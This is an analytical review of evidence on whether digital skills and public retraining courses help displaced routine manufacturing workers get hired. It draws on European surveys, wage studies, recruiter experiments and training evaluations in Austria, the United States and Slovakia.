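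Koen Nijland and colleagues studied production workers at small and medium-sized manufacturers and found a widening divide in skills and tasks, according to a 2025 editorial in the European Journal of Workplace Innovation. Firms differed in how much they trained people for the new work. The editorial describes a comparison of workplaces that installed identical collaborative robot arms. The results varied with management, workplace culture and the workers themselves. It also summarises a study of the Swedish steel industry, which found that blue-collar workers were still excluded although companies talked about including them.

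On this evidence, most operators need to use a digital interface, a smaller group needs to trace faults through several systems, and few need to program. The Nordic manufacturers are a reason to expect the last two groups to grow, although their plants were among the more advanced.

### Is there a digital skills gap?

Lloyd and Payne argue that British politicians exaggerate what lower-skilled jobs require when they speak of a "digital skills crisis", as do the many policy reports warning that low-skilled workers will be left behind. Even the picking-system job requires only what most official classifications call basic digital skills, and none of the workers they studied had to take an outside course in digital skills. Most learned from a colleague, a trainer or the machine's supplier, and already knew the basics from using a phone or buying a train ticket from a machine.

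The Danish job advertisements are consistent with this argument, since automating firms did not clearly ask production workers for new skills. But the advertisements are a poor measure of demand for basic digital skills, which employers may expect without mentioning.

Cedefop's *Setting Europe on course for a human digital transition* (2022) reports a 2021 survey of more than 46,000 employees in the EU, Norway and Iceland. Of these, 52 per cent said they needed to develop their computer skills further, at least to a moderate extent. This is weak evidence of the gap that Lloyd and Payne doubt, because the question was about what people needed to do their job "even better". A competent engineer who wants to learn a new design program would say yes, and an operator who struggles with a simple screen but sees no use for more training might say no.

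Seventy-five per cent of workers in the most digital jobs reported a need to improve, compared with 22 per cent of those in jobs with no digital work. So did 60 per cent of professionals, compared with 37 per cent of workers in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and labourers. If the answers showed who is falling behind, these gaps would probably be reversed, so the 52 per cent is better understood as a measure of how much people could still learn.

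Cedefop also asked people what they did at work, and their answers are more informative about factories. In manufacturing, 54 per cent of workers used a computerised machine and 17 per cent worked with or operated a robot. Across all industries, only 7 per cent of workers wrote programs. Cedefop sorted jobs by the number and difficulty of the computer applications people used.

| Digital intensity of job | Manual occupations | Skilled occupations |
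|---|---|---|
| No computer devices | 26% | 3% |
| Low (such as email and word processing) | 34% | 25% |
| Medium (such as job-specific software) | 28% | 51% |
| High (such as programming or maintaining IT systems) | 13% | 21% |

Cedefop uses "skilled" to mean managers, professionals and technicians. Its manual occupations include builders and drivers as well as factory workers. Six in ten manual workers had jobs with little or no computer use, which supports Lloyd and Payne. However, the index leaves out computerised machines, so it understates the digital work of someone who runs a computer-controlled lathe. The 13 per cent in highly digital jobs also suggest that the advanced tasks at the Nordic plants extend beyond a few model factories.

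Short learning times also support the sceptics. Half of the people who had to learn a new digital technology for work mastered the one they used most often within a week. Cedefop adds that claims of rapidly growing demand for advanced skills often rest on online job advertisements, which over-represent highly skilled professions.

The survey's findings are less reassuring for people with no digital experience. About 13 per cent of employees used no computer device at work, and more than seven in ten of them had not used one in an earlier job either. Cedefop estimates that 31 per cent of non-users could benefit from training to use the internet. At one of the Norwegian hospitals, the worker in charge of the transport robots told Lloyd and Payne that the job couldn't be given to someone who had never used a PC.

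Lloyd and Payne interviewed people who already had jobs, so they were less likely to meet applicants whom employers had rejected for lacking basic skills. Even a small skill gap can matter in hiring, because employers often prefer applicants who already know the work to those who could learn it quickly. Lloyd and Payne give strong evidence about how hard the skills are to learn at work, but they don't show that applicants who lack those skills can get hired.

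### Programming, experience and artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change which digital skills operators need, but there is little direct evidence yet. In Cedefop's 2021 survey, about 1 per cent of workers wrote programs using AI methods. The Danish advertisements also end in 2021, and Lloyd and Payne finished their interviews in 2019. All of this evidence predates the wide use of AI systems that write code from instructions in ordinary language.

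Such systems could make knowing a programming language less valuable. An operator who wants a robot to place boxes 2 centimetres further apart might describe the change and let an AI system write the code. The operator would still need to know the line well enough to notice if the boxes then hit a guard rail. If plants use AI in this way, understanding the process and testing changes safely would become more important, and a long programming course would be less useful preparation for an operator's job.

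AI could also replace some of the experience that protects older workers. In a review of earlier research, Szalavetz describes engineers who once relied on experience to find production bottlenecks and now use machine-learning systems that recommend what to do. Similar systems could advise operators when to adjust a machine. New recruits might then need less than two years to learn a job like the one at the confectionery plant, which would help displaced workers from other industries but weaken the position of existing workers. Digital instructions can also leave workers with less to decide, so a job that is easier to enter may be more routine and easier to automate later.

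### Who gets the jobs?

Existing employees have the best chance of filling the new jobs. All four companies in Davidsson and Steen's study preferred to train their own staff, partly to keep their knowledge of the product and partly because of employment law. Their second choice was to hire, when staff lacked a skill or had no time to learn it. They brought in consultants for specialised tasks such as installing new systems, because that knowledge goes out of date quickly.

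Young people have an established route into these jobs through apprenticeships. Three of the four companies had affiliated vocational schools, which supplied apprentices trained for their plants. The Norwegian food and drink plants were also moving towards apprenticeships when they recruited operators from outside. The British drinks plant recruited both apprentices and experienced people, which gives an operator from a closed factory a better chance of being hired. Apprenticeships can be open to adults too, but a 48-year-old with a mortgage may not be able to live on an apprentice's pay.

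Displaced workers might also find temporary work. At the least digital of the four companies, agency workers made up about a quarter of the staff. Its union representative wanted the company to use them less on the assembly lines and more in jobs with short training times, such as driving a forklift or preparing parts. A displaced assembler could do such a job almost immediately. But the plan was for permanent assemblers to take over these jobs whenever production fell, so the temporary workers would be the first to lose their jobs.

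The simplest jobs working with robots may be the easiest to get. A displaced packer could learn to run the packing robot at the British food plant in days, but would again be doing repetitive work that a better machine might take over. More secure jobs, such as operating the picking system, went to existing staff who had months to learn them. An unemployed person has to persuade an employer they have never worked for to pay for those months of learning.

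Very few studies follow displaced routine workers into automated plants, so how often they get either kind of job is unknown. Studies of plant closures usually do not record whether the new employer had installed robots or AI systems. Hellsten and colleagues counted the workers hired by automating firms, but did not report whether they came from school, another employer or unemployment. The plant studies also did not follow unsuccessful applicants.

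Denmark already has most of the records such a study would need. Its registers cover the whole working-age population and include jobs, schooling and publicly funded training, and Hellsten and colleagues have shown how to identify automating firms. Researchers could follow operators from closed plants and compare how often automating and other firms hired them. They could also check whether operators who had taken a course in computer-controlled machining were hired more often than similar operators who had not, although people who choose such courses may differ in other ways.

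## Do digital skills themselves improve the chance of being hired?

After Ford closed its plant in Genk, workers with digital skills were more likely than their colleagues to find new jobs, but they may also have had other advantages, such as being younger or better educated. Falck, Heimisch-Roecker and Wiederhold (2020), in *Returns to ICT Skills*, analysed a test of practical computer skills that workers in 19 countries took in 2011 and 2012. Workers aged 20 to 34 scored 298 points on average, compared with 267 for those aged 55 to 65. Workers with tertiary education averaged 301, compared with 277 for the rest. Employers may prefer younger or better-educated applicants for reasons unrelated to their computer skills.

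An invented example of 200 displaced workers illustrates how much this can distort a comparison.

| Back in work after a year (invented) | With digital skills | Without digital skills | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational diploma | 60 of 80 (75%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 5 points |
| No vocational diploma | 9 of 20 (45%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 5 points |
| All workers | 69 of 100 (69%) | 46 of 100 (46%) | 23 points |

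The reemployment rate is 23 percentage points higher for workers with digital skills than for those without, but only 5 points higher among workers with the same schooling. The other 18 points come from a difference in schooling, since 80 of the 100 workers with digital skills have a diploma, compared with 20 of the 100 without the skills.

Traits that surveys rarely measure, such as persistence, could account for the remaining 5 points. Researchers can also underestimate the effect of digital skills by adjusting for too much. If an assembler became a technician because she could use diagnostic software, comparing her only with other technicians would hide part of the skill's benefit.

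### Computers, pencils and pay

Economists have debated this question for decades, mostly in research on wages. Wages are less direct evidence than hiring, but employers who pay extra for a skill presumably also look for it in applicants.

Surveys in the United States and Germany found that people who used a computer at work earned considerably more than people who didn't. DiNardo and Pischke (1997), in *The returns to computer use revisited*, asked whether computer skills were the reason. They used three large German surveys, the last from 1991–92, that also recorded which other tools people used at work. Workers who used calculators, telephones, pens or pencils earned a large premium too, and the premium for pencils was similar to the one for computers.

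Almost everyone can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for that ability. Pencil users probably earned more because they tended to have office jobs, or abilities that the surveys didn't record. The same could be true of computer users, so a wage gap between users and non-users is poor evidence of the value of computer skills, though those skills may still have value.

*The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (Spitz-Oener, 2007) repeated the analysis with the 1998–99 wave of the same German survey, adjusting for more and more differences between workers.

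| Differences taken into account | Premium for computer users | Premium for pencil users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 6% |
| Schooling, experience and other personal characteristics | 20% | 3% |
| Also tasks at work | 13% | 2%, could be chance |
| Also employer and region | 13% | 2%, could be chance |
| Also occupation | 8% | Under 1%, could be chance |

The pencil premium had almost disappeared, while part of the computer premium remained. Spitz-Oener tentatively explains this by the tasks that users of each tool did. In 1979, both tools were typical of office workers, technicians and sales clerks. Twenty years later, computer users still had those jobs and did more analytical and interactive work, while pencil users were more often mechanics, electricians or nurses.

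This weakens the comparison between the two tools, but computer use could still reflect other differences between workers or their jobs. The original premium fell by almost three quarters as Spitz-Oener added more information about both, and further information might have reduced it again. The premium was also higher for people who already used computers than it would have been for non-users, which suggests that those who gained most from computers were the most likely to use them. An assembler who starts using one should therefore expect less than the average premium.

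### Using telephone lines to isolate the effect of skill

To better judge whether digital skills raise pay, researchers need something that improved some people's skills but didn't affect their pay in any other way. Falck and colleagues used old telephone networks.

1. Early broadband ran over copper telephone wires, so countries with more telephone lines in 1996 could connect more homes sooner.
2. People with fast internet access practised more and became more skilled. The effect was strongest among those who were starting work or university at the time, and who were 35 to 44 when they took the test.
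3. In countries with more telephone lines, this age group should therefore have a larger lead in skills over people aged 55 to 65. If employers reward the skills, its lead in pay should be larger as well.

Dividing one difference by the other gives the return to skill:

return = (extra lead in pay) / (extra lead in skills)

Suppose that people aged 35 to 44 lead the oldest group in both digital skills and pay, and that in a well-connected country their skills lead is 0.4 standard deviations larger, and their pay lead 10 percentage points larger, than in a poorly connected one. The return to digital skills is then 10/0.4, or 25 per cent per standard deviation. Wealthy countries have both more telephones and higher wages, but this does not distort the result if wealth raises pay equally at every age. The actual calculation uses four age groups and all 19 countries.

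Falck and colleagues estimated that an increase in digital skills of one standard deviation (41 points) raised wages by about 24 per cent. That increase is roughly twice what pupils gain between lower and upper secondary school. Raising an average American worker's score by 14 points, to the Japanese average, the highest of any country, would increase pay by about 8 per cent.

This method is a better answer to the pencil objection than controlling for more worker characteristics, because workers' abilities did not determine how many telephone lines their country had in 1996. Falck and colleagues also checked whether the telephone network predicted things it should not affect. It did not predict the computer skills of first-generation immigrants, who had probably learned them elsewhere. It also did not predict reading or number skills once the researchers accounted for computer skills.

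They found a similar return in West Germany, where homes more than 4,200 metres from their telephone exchange could not get early broadband. Residents of municipalities beyond that distance had lower computer skills, and the implied return was 31 per cent for each standard deviation of those skills. But only 13 of the 204 municipalities in the sample were that far away.

The international estimate is large but uncertain. It would be too high if early broadband had raised the pay of people in their late thirties and early forties in some way other than through their skills. Falck and colleagues tested several such explanations and still found that digital skills raised pay. However, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance when they allowed for other influences on pay shared by people of the same age group and country. They also cite an American experiment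 that found no effect of computer skills on earnings. In that study, Fairlie and Bahr (2017) followed disadvantaged college students for seven years after some had been randomly chosen to receive a computer.

If the telephone-line estimate is right, digital skills help people leave routine work. Falck and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the pay gain to moves into occupations with more abstract tasks. An increase of one standard deviation in skill raised the abstract content of a person's job by about the difference between an assembler's job and a sales worker's. Employers must have been willing to hire or promote people into those jobs, so this is indirect evidence about hiring.

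The study by Falck and colleagues covers only people who had jobs, and skills built up over a decade or more. It also leaves out people who did not take the test on a computer. More than a fifth of all participants had never used a computer, failed a check of the basics or chose to answer on paper. When the researchers included these people and gave them very low scores, the estimated returns to digital skills tended to rise.

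### Digital skills and employment in the OECD's 2023 survey

The test came from the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A newer round in 2023 covered about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies, according to the OECD, but it doesn't update the measure of digital skills because the test changed. The earlier round specifically tested how well people processed information in digital environments, according to the OECD's *The relevance of information processing skills in rapidly changing societies*. The 2023 round tested "adaptive problem solving", the ability to reach a goal in a changing situation when no method is immediately available.

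The OECD's *Adult problem solving skills* reports that people who were better at problem solving earned more and were more likely to be in the labour force, even after adjustment for other factors. But the labour force includes people who are looking for work, so higher participation does not mean that better problem solvers found jobs more easily.

The survey's employment results are for numeracy. The OECD's *Outcomes of investment in skills* reports that an increase of one standard deviation in numeracy was associated with an employment rate only about 1 percentage point higher. The links between skills, education and employment were weaker than ten years earlier, possibly because employers in 2023 had more trouble finding staff.

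A skill could greatly improve job seekers' chance of being hired yet make little difference to employment among all adults. If 5 per cent of adults look for work during a year and a skill raises their chance of finding it by 20 percentage points, employment among all adults rises by only 1 point. A survey of the whole population is therefore a poor way to find out what helps displaced workers.

### What recruiters prefer

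Experiments can test the effect of digital skills on hiring more directly. Researchers invent applicants, assign digital skills to them at random and ask recruiters to judge them. Because the assignment is random, applicants with the skills are no better educated or more experienced on average than those without them.

In *Digital economy, technological competencies and the job matching process*, Zamberlan, Tomelleri and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with 1,976 people who had recruiting experience in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Each read six short descriptions of applicants and rated from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to hire each one. The jobs were business services manager, production engineer, bookkeeper and mechatronic technician. The descriptions also varied in the applicants' sex, age, education and recent unemployment. Every applicant had a reference from their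 last employer that praised their motivation, so recruiters had less reason to treat digital skills as a sign of motivation.

All applicants had at least basic digital skills, such as using email, the internet and simple databases. Those with intermediate skills could also do some programming and use diagnostic or technical software. Those with advanced skills were expert programmers who could handle large datasets and program robots.

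| Change in hiring rating (0–10 scale) | United Kingdom | Germany | Italy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate instead of basic digital skills | +0.52 | +0.13 | +0.14 | +0.27 |
| Advanced instead of basic digital skills | +1.02 | +0.53 | +0.56 | +0.71 |
| Tertiary instead of secondary education | +0.20 | +0.22 | +0.46 | +0.30 |

Advanced digital skills mattered more than a degree in all three countries. Zamberlan and colleagues suggest that British recruiters value digital skills more because British school qualifications are a weaker guide to what an applicant can do. In Germany, recruiters can already judge much of this from vocational certificates.

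Intermediate skills raised applicants' ratings by 0.38 points for manager and engineer jobs but only 0.15 for bookkeeper and technician jobs. The lower figure combines two groups. Among applicants with secondary education, the right level for these jobs, intermediate skills raised ratings by 0.38. Among overqualified applicants with tertiary education, they made no clear difference, and in Italy they lowered ratings by 0.41. Displaced factory workers are much more like the applicants with secondary education, so the 0.15 figure probably understates the value of intermediate skills to displaced workers. Advanced skills raised ratings by between 0.63 and 0.77 for every combination of schooling and job.

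German personnel managers also valued computer skills when choosing between young applicants in an experiment. Piopiunik, Schwerdt and colleagues, in *Skills, signals, and employability* (2020), showed 579 managers pairs of invented CVs and asked which applicant they would rather interview. About half the managers chose between 17-year-olds applying for apprenticeships, and the rest chose between business graduates applying for trainee posts.

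Extended computer skills raised an apprenticeship applicant's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points. Given two otherwise equal CVs, managers would choose the applicant with these skills about 59 per cent of the time and the applicant without them about 41 per cent. School marks one full grade better raised the chance by 22 points, and voluntary work raised it by 37. The effect of computer skills looked larger for young women than for young men, but the difference could be due to chance.

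Among business graduates, extended computer skills made no difference. Piopiunik and colleagues suggest that managers assume graduates already have them. A skill on a CV can help only if it gives the employer new information. Results for managers and engineers in the three-country experiment may differ because those applicants had much more specialised skills.

The managers had to choose exactly one applicant from each pair, whereas a real employer might interview both or neither. Piopiunik and colleagues acknowledge that this forced choice probably exaggerates the effects. The experiment also measures only an applicant's advantage over a rival, which disappears if both list computer skills, so it cannot show whether more people would find work if everyone learned them.

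### A test with real applications

In both experiments, the recruiters knew that the applicants were invented. Falk, Lalive and Zweimüller (2005), in *The success of job applications*, instead sent real applications on behalf of ten unemployed people in Zurich who were taking basic computer courses. They sent 95 applications before the courses ended and 96 afterwards. The later applications differed only in mentioning the course and including the certificate.

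The certificate did not help applicants get interviews. Employers offered interviews for 18 per cent of the applications without it and 11 per cent of those with it. Part of this gap arose because one person who was never offered an interview accounted for 22 of the applications with a certificate but only 7 of those without. After adjusting for the applicant and the type of vacancy, the difference was 3 percentage points and could easily be due to chance.

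The certificate's estimated effect was about 20 points lower for vacancies that asked for computer skills than for those that didn't. Falk and colleagues suggest that employers may take a certificate from a beginners' course as a sign that the applicant has no advanced skills.

The experiment had only ten applicants, so it may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. It also took place in 1999 and 2000, when fewer employers assumed applicants had basic computer skills. Still, it suggests that listing a digital skill does not always make an application stronger.

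### Would digital skills get a displaced assembler hired?

None of these experiments tested assemblers or machine operators who had lost their jobs in a plant closure. The mechatronic technician is the closest match, but Zamberlan and colleagues report results for technicians and bookkeepers together. Only 18 per cent of their recruiters worked in manufacturing. All their applicants were 35 or 45, so the results do not cover the workers in their late fifties who had the most trouble after the Swiss closures. More than half of the managers who chose apprentices in the German experiment worked in manufacturing, but they were judging teenagers with almost no work experience.

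The effect for assemblers could be larger or smaller than for these applicants. Employers may not expect a 50-year-old assembler to know technical software, so they might learn more from seeing it on an assembler's application than on a graduate's. But many displaced assemblers have to change occupation, and employers prefer applicants who have done similar work. In the three-country experiment, all the applicants had studied a subject related to the vacancy. Employers might reject an assembler without such a background before considering their digital skills.

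A higher rating may also not lead to a job offer. Zamberlan and colleagues describe the 0.71-point increase for advanced skills as a 7.1 per cent higher chance of being hired, but it is only a shift in ratings on a 10-point scale. Suppose a recruiter would rate an applicant 6.0 without the skills and 6.7 with them. The applicant would need the skills to beat a best rival who scored 6.5, but would lose to one who scored 8 with or without them.

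The recruiters' ratings may have reflected a general impression of each applicant more than a real decision. Digital skills had much the same effect whether Zamberlan and colleagues asked about inviting, shortlisting or hiring an applicant, although employers invite many more people than they hire. The researchers also left out 104 people who had given every applicant the same score. Including them would lower the effect of advanced skills slightly, to about 0.67.

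Some evidence suggests that hypothetical choices are informative. In the German experiment, managers' choices generally matched the priorities they reported for real applicants. Piopiunik and colleagues also cite research in which people's survey answers closely matched their real-life behavior. The experiments are therefore good evidence that many recruiters prefer applicants with strong digital skills, but they reveal little about how many more job offers those skills would bring.

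Few operators use the skills that recruiters valued most. An assembler who learns to follow prompts and enter data on a screen reaches roughly the level that Zamberlan and colleagues gave their least skilled applicants. Their experiment cannot show whether basic skills are better than none. There is stronger evidence that learning to program robots helps people get hired, but mainly for technicians' and engineers' jobs, and the experiment's applicants for those jobs already had a relevant qualification.

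## Can training help routine workers back into work?

Recruiters prefer applicants with strong digital skills, but this helps displaced operators only if they can learn those skills and then persuade an employer to hire them. Public employment services pay for many courses meant to help them do both. The courses' effect is hard to measure because people who take them differ from people who don't, and a course takes time that people could have spent looking for a job.

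### Problems with comparing trainees and other job seekers

Motivated job seekers are more likely to ask for a course, so trainees may find work sooner than others even if the course teaches them nothing. But caseworkers, the officials who advise unemployed people, may give places to those with the worst prospects, which can make a useful course look ineffective.

Comparing trainees' pay before and after a course leads to a different error, overstating the course's effect when pay would have recovered anyway. Earnings often fall shortly before people enrol, since a bad spell at work makes them look for training. Economists call this fall Ashenfelter's dip. Suppose an operator normally earns €9,000 a quarter, but earnings drop to €6,000 when the plant cuts shifts. The operator then takes a course and earns €8,000 afterwards, an apparent gain of €2,000. If a similar operator's earnings recovered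 from €6,000 to €7,500 without a course, the course added only €500.

The results also depend on when researchers measure employment. Trainees apply for fewer jobs during a course, so at first fewer of them are in work than similar people who kept searching. This is called the lock-in effect. A study that stops after six months may find that a course reduced employment, even if the trainees would have been ahead after two years.

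### Courses for unemployed people in Austria

In *Automation, Unemployment, and the Role of Labor Market Training* (2021), Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer asked whether public training courses make up for the disadvantage of people from routine jobs. An earlier version, *Automation, Offshoring, and the Role of Public Policies* (2019), gives the details. The researchers drew a random sample of 30,000 men and 30,000 women who had been unemployed at least once between 2000 and 2013, and followed them in official records until 2016.

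In 2000, men whose last occupation was one standard deviation more routine found jobs at an 8 per cent lower rate. By 2014 the gap had doubled to 16 per cent for men, while for women it stayed at about 15 per cent. Routine workers who found jobs tended to earn more than otherwise similar people. The researchers attribute this to a shift towards fewer but more productive jobs.

The researchers used the timing of courses to isolate the effect of training. Austrian caseworkers assign courses at short notice, and people who refuse may lose benefits, so job seekers can rarely predict the exact starting date. If people find jobs faster soon after a course, whether it began in their second month of unemployment or their eighth, the course is the likely reason. Many people in the sample had been unemployed several times, so the researchers could also account for lasting differences in ability. The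 method would fail if people stopped applying for jobs because they expected a course to start soon.

Training raised the rate at which men found jobs by about 75 per cent, and the rate for women by even more. These effects are far larger than routine workers' disadvantage, but they leave out the time spent on the course, which averaged about three months. The table applies the 75 per cent increase to three invented job seekers, assuming that nobody finds work during the course and that the effect does not fade.

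| Expected search without a course | Search after a three-month course | Course and search together | Effect on time without work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.9 months | 5.9 months | 0.9 months longer |
| 7 months | 4.0 months | 7.0 months | None |
| 10 months | 5.7 months | 8.7 months | 1.3 months shorter |

On these assumptions, a course saves time only for people who would otherwise have searched for more than seven months. But half of the Austrian men's periods of unemployment that ended in a job lasted no more than 81 days. Courses are therefore most useful if caseworkers can identify the people who would search longest, and a routine occupation is one sign of a long search.

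Caseworkers gave routine workers some priority in 2000, sending them on courses sooner than others. Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer estimated that training at the time shortened the job search by about 15 per cent for someone from an average occupation. For people from occupations one standard deviation more routine, the reduction was 19.5 per cent among men and 21 per cent among women. This extra benefit later shrank, in part because caseworkers gave routine workers less priority. That change accounts for almost all of the decline among women and about half among men. The rest of the decline among men came from courses becoming less effective for routine workers.

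Courses helped better-educated men more than men without a university entrance qualification, who needed the help more. Among the less-educated men, routine workers' disadvantage grew from 12 per cent to 20 per cent, while better-educated routine workers had almost none. Courses also shortened the job search by up to 10 percentage points more for younger people than for older ones.

Trainees found jobs faster, but the jobs were somewhat worse. Training lowered pay in the next job, and women who had taken a course left that job at an 11 per cent higher rate. Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer conclude that caseworkers cared more about getting people back to work quickly than about the quality of the work. Some courses covered information technology or business, but the records don't identify which course each person took, so the results cannot show whether digital courses did better.

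### Retraining in the United States

The United States spent 0.03 per cent of national output on training in 2016, compared with 0.44 per cent in Austria, according to OECD figures that Schmidpeter and Winter-Ebmer cite. One American programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits to people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Many of them had worked in factories that closed, so they resemble displaced operators more closely than the Austrian sample does.

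Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used 20 years of earnings records to measure the programme's effect. Government investigators decide whether each group of laid-off workers qualifies, and some investigators approve more cases than others. Which investigator a group gets is close to random, so Hyman could compare workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with workers whose cases went to strict ones:

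effect of approval = (difference in average earnings) / (difference in approval rates)

Suppose lenient investigators approve 80 per cent of cases and strict ones 60 per cent, and workers with lenient investigators later earn $800 a year more on average. Only 20 in every 100 workers are approved only because their investigator is lenient, so the effect on each of them averages $800/0.2, or $4,000 a year.

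Hyman found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, partly because more of them were in work. The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. The estimate covers retraining and longer benefits together, since approval brought both.

An official evaluation was much less favourable. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) found that the programme did not improve participants' employment, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation that was urging Congress to let the programme expire, also reported that three earlier evaluations reached the same conclusion.

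Lock-in, the time participants spend in training instead of working, may explain part of the disagreement. Participants in full-time training could draw cash payments for up to two years, and for another six months if they needed remedial education. An evaluation that follows people for only a few years therefore covers much of their time in class but little of the period when they would benefit from it. The comparison group also matters, because people who lose their jobs to imports may have worse prospects than other job seekers who look similar on paper. Hyman avoids this problem by comparing only people who had applied to the programme.

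A newer study, *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), covers the main American training programme, which serves both low-income and laid-off people. The study matched about 108,000 people who took courses between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who received only job-search help. It grouped trainees by how much of their previous occupation's work AI could potentially do. In the three quarters after leaving the programme, trainees from the more exposed occupations earned about $1,470 (14 per cent) more per quarter than their matches. Their gain was about 25 per cent smaller than that of trainees from less exposed occupations.

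The less exposed group is more relevant to factory workers. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that its typical members were movers, packagers and industrial truck drivers. The exposed group included many cashiers, office clerks and customer service representatives. The measure of AI exposure correlates strongly with routine cognitive tasks, so the $1,470 figure is mainly evidence about routine office and service workers.

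These gains are mostly differences in pay among people who had found jobs, because the main sample includes only those with earnings in every quarter observed. The estimates hardly changed when Hyman and colleagues dropped this restriction. A bigger concern is that people who want a course may also be more determined to find better work, although caseworkers decide who may enrol. Three quarters is also too short to show whether the gain fades, as it did for workers displaced by trade.

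Most of the gain came in the latest years, when employers were short of staff. In a revised version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues estimate that AI-exposed workers gained about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024. They suggest that employers who can't find experienced applicants pay more attention to a training certificate. If so, a course would help less in a town where a large plant has just closed. But Card and colleagues' (2018) review of more than 200 evaluations, which Hyman and colleagues cite, suggests that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce.

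It is also unclear whether the programme moves people out of work that machines may take over. The revised version attributes most of the gains to moves into occupations less exposed to AI. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) used more than 23 million records from the same programme for 2017–2023 and measured exposure by routine intensity. It found that participants rarely moved into less exposed work and that many returned to their old field. Most of the successful cases came from wage gains, some of which may only have been a recovery from a temporary dip.

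Both results can be true if most participants stay in similar work and the minority who leave gain a lot. The samples also differ. The programme funded only about 1.7 million courses between 2012 and 2023, so most of the 23 million records must belong to people who received other help, such as job-search assistance.

### A digital course or training for a particular job?

Displaced assemblers could take a general computer course or train for a specific occupation. The Zurich experiment with real job applications found no benefit from a certificate in basic computing, though it had only ten applicants. Advanced courses may do better, but they are harder to complete and usually lead to jobs where employers also want experience.

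American trainees who aimed for occupations highly exposed to AI gained about $1,040 a quarter, roughly 29 per cent less than the average gain for people from exposed occupations. This does not test digital courses, because an occupation can be exposed to AI when software could do the work, as in a call centre, even if the staff need few digital skills. Still, the result suggests that workers should consider whether demand for an occupation will last before they train for it.

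Job seekers in Slovakia can choose their own course and provider, and few choose computing. *Afraid of Automation?*, by Košťálová, Lafférs and Štefánik, studied people who started courses in the first half of 2015. About two thirds of them took one of the six most popular courses, which trained healthcare assistants, accountants, beauticians, welders, truck drivers and security guards. The researchers compared 1,732 people on these courses with unemployed people of the same sex who had taken no course, adjusting for up to 123 characteristics of the job seekers and the places where they lived.

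At first, participants were less likely to be in work. Later the effects became positive or too small to distinguish from zero, depending on the course. Beauticians were an exception in the official Slovak employment records, perhaps because many worked informally. Some other trainees appear to have used their courses to find jobs abroad, which would also not appear in those records.

Men's courses tended to prepare them for occupations that were easier to automate than average, while women's courses prepared them for occupations that were harder to automate. On an index of automation risk, the men's three target occupations scored between 0.58 and 0.75 and the women's between 0.27 and 0.38. Even the men's target occupations were usually less at risk than the jobs they had lost. But Košťálová and colleagues found that differences in automation risk did not explain which courses helped people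 find work. A welding course can lead to a job now even if robots may do much of the welding in ten years. The researchers did not observe which occupations people entered, so some people who trained as welders may never have worked as welders.

Letting people choose their own course seems to do no harm. Košťálová and colleagues describe a randomised American trial by Perez and colleagues (2011) that compared three ways of choosing a course. Participants with the most freedom had the best outcomes, including employment, and were less likely to drop out than those whose counsellors guided them closely.

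The best training depends on why a worker can't find a job. If local employers want newer skills, a machinist can take a course in programming computer-controlled lathes, which teaches digital skills close to their old job. If local demand for routine work has fallen, training as a maintenance technician or healthcare assistant takes longer but leads to work with more vacancies in many places. A general computer course is most useful to someone who can't yet use a computer well enough to apply for jobs or start vocational training.

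### New apprentices with newer skills

Displaced workers who retrain may have to compete with young people who learned the latest skills from the start. German apprentices follow a legally binding curriculum for their occupation, which the authorities update from time to time. In *The Supply of Expertise* (2024), vom Baur, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage estimated that these updates account for two thirds of the shift away from routine skills among people with vocational training. A later version, *Expertise at Work* (2025), covers five decades of curricula and finds that technological change prompts these updates.

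Workers who trained under an updated curriculum earned more, especially in occupations exposed to new technology, and were more likely to stay in the occupation they had trained for. Wages fell for older workers in the same occupations, which vom Baur and colleagues take as a sign that these workers' skills had become outdated.

This supports the idea that vocational training can keep up with technology, but the gains went to newcomers. Teaching a 50-year-old machinist the current curriculum might reverse the loss if outdated skills caused it, but would help less if wages fell because more people were competing for the same jobs. An apprenticeship also lasts years and includes work at a company, while the average Austrian course lasted three months, so employers may not value the two equally.

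Competition can also make courses look better than they are. Suppose 100 displaced operators apply for 60 jobs that employers would fill with or without a course. If 50 of the operators take a course and 40 of them are hired, compared with 20 of the other 50, the course appears to raise the chance of a job by 40 percentage points, but it only changed who was hired. Comparisons of trainees with other job seekers, including those in the Slovak and American studies, generally can't detect this. A course increases total employment only if it helps fill vacancies that would have stayed open or leads employers to create new ones.

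### Who receives digital training?

Workers who learn new technology while they still have a job may not need a course if their workplace closes. *Technological Change and the Upskilling of European Workers* (McGuinness, Redmond and colleagues, 2025) examines who receives training, using Cedefop's 2021 survey of employees. The table gives figures from the version in *Human-centred digital transitions and skill mismatches in European workplaces*, a collection edited by Pouliakas and Santangelo (2026). The last column adjusts for schooling, industry, digital tasks and other differences.

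| New digital technology in the job in the past year | Share of employees | Had job-related training | Extra chance of training, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 51% | |
| Yes, but tasks stayed the same | 14% | 74% | 14 points |
| Yes, and it removed tasks | 5% | 81% | 20 points |
| Yes, and it added tasks | 10% | 84% | 23 points |
| Yes, and it did both | 13% | 88% | 26 points |

Employees whose work is changing are much more likely to receive training. McGuinness and colleagues found that people in repetitive jobs were no less likely than others to receive it after adjusting for such differences, including differences in digital tasks. But repetitive work is not always routine, and if assemblers receive less training because they use fewer digital tools, adjusting for digital tasks may hide that gap.

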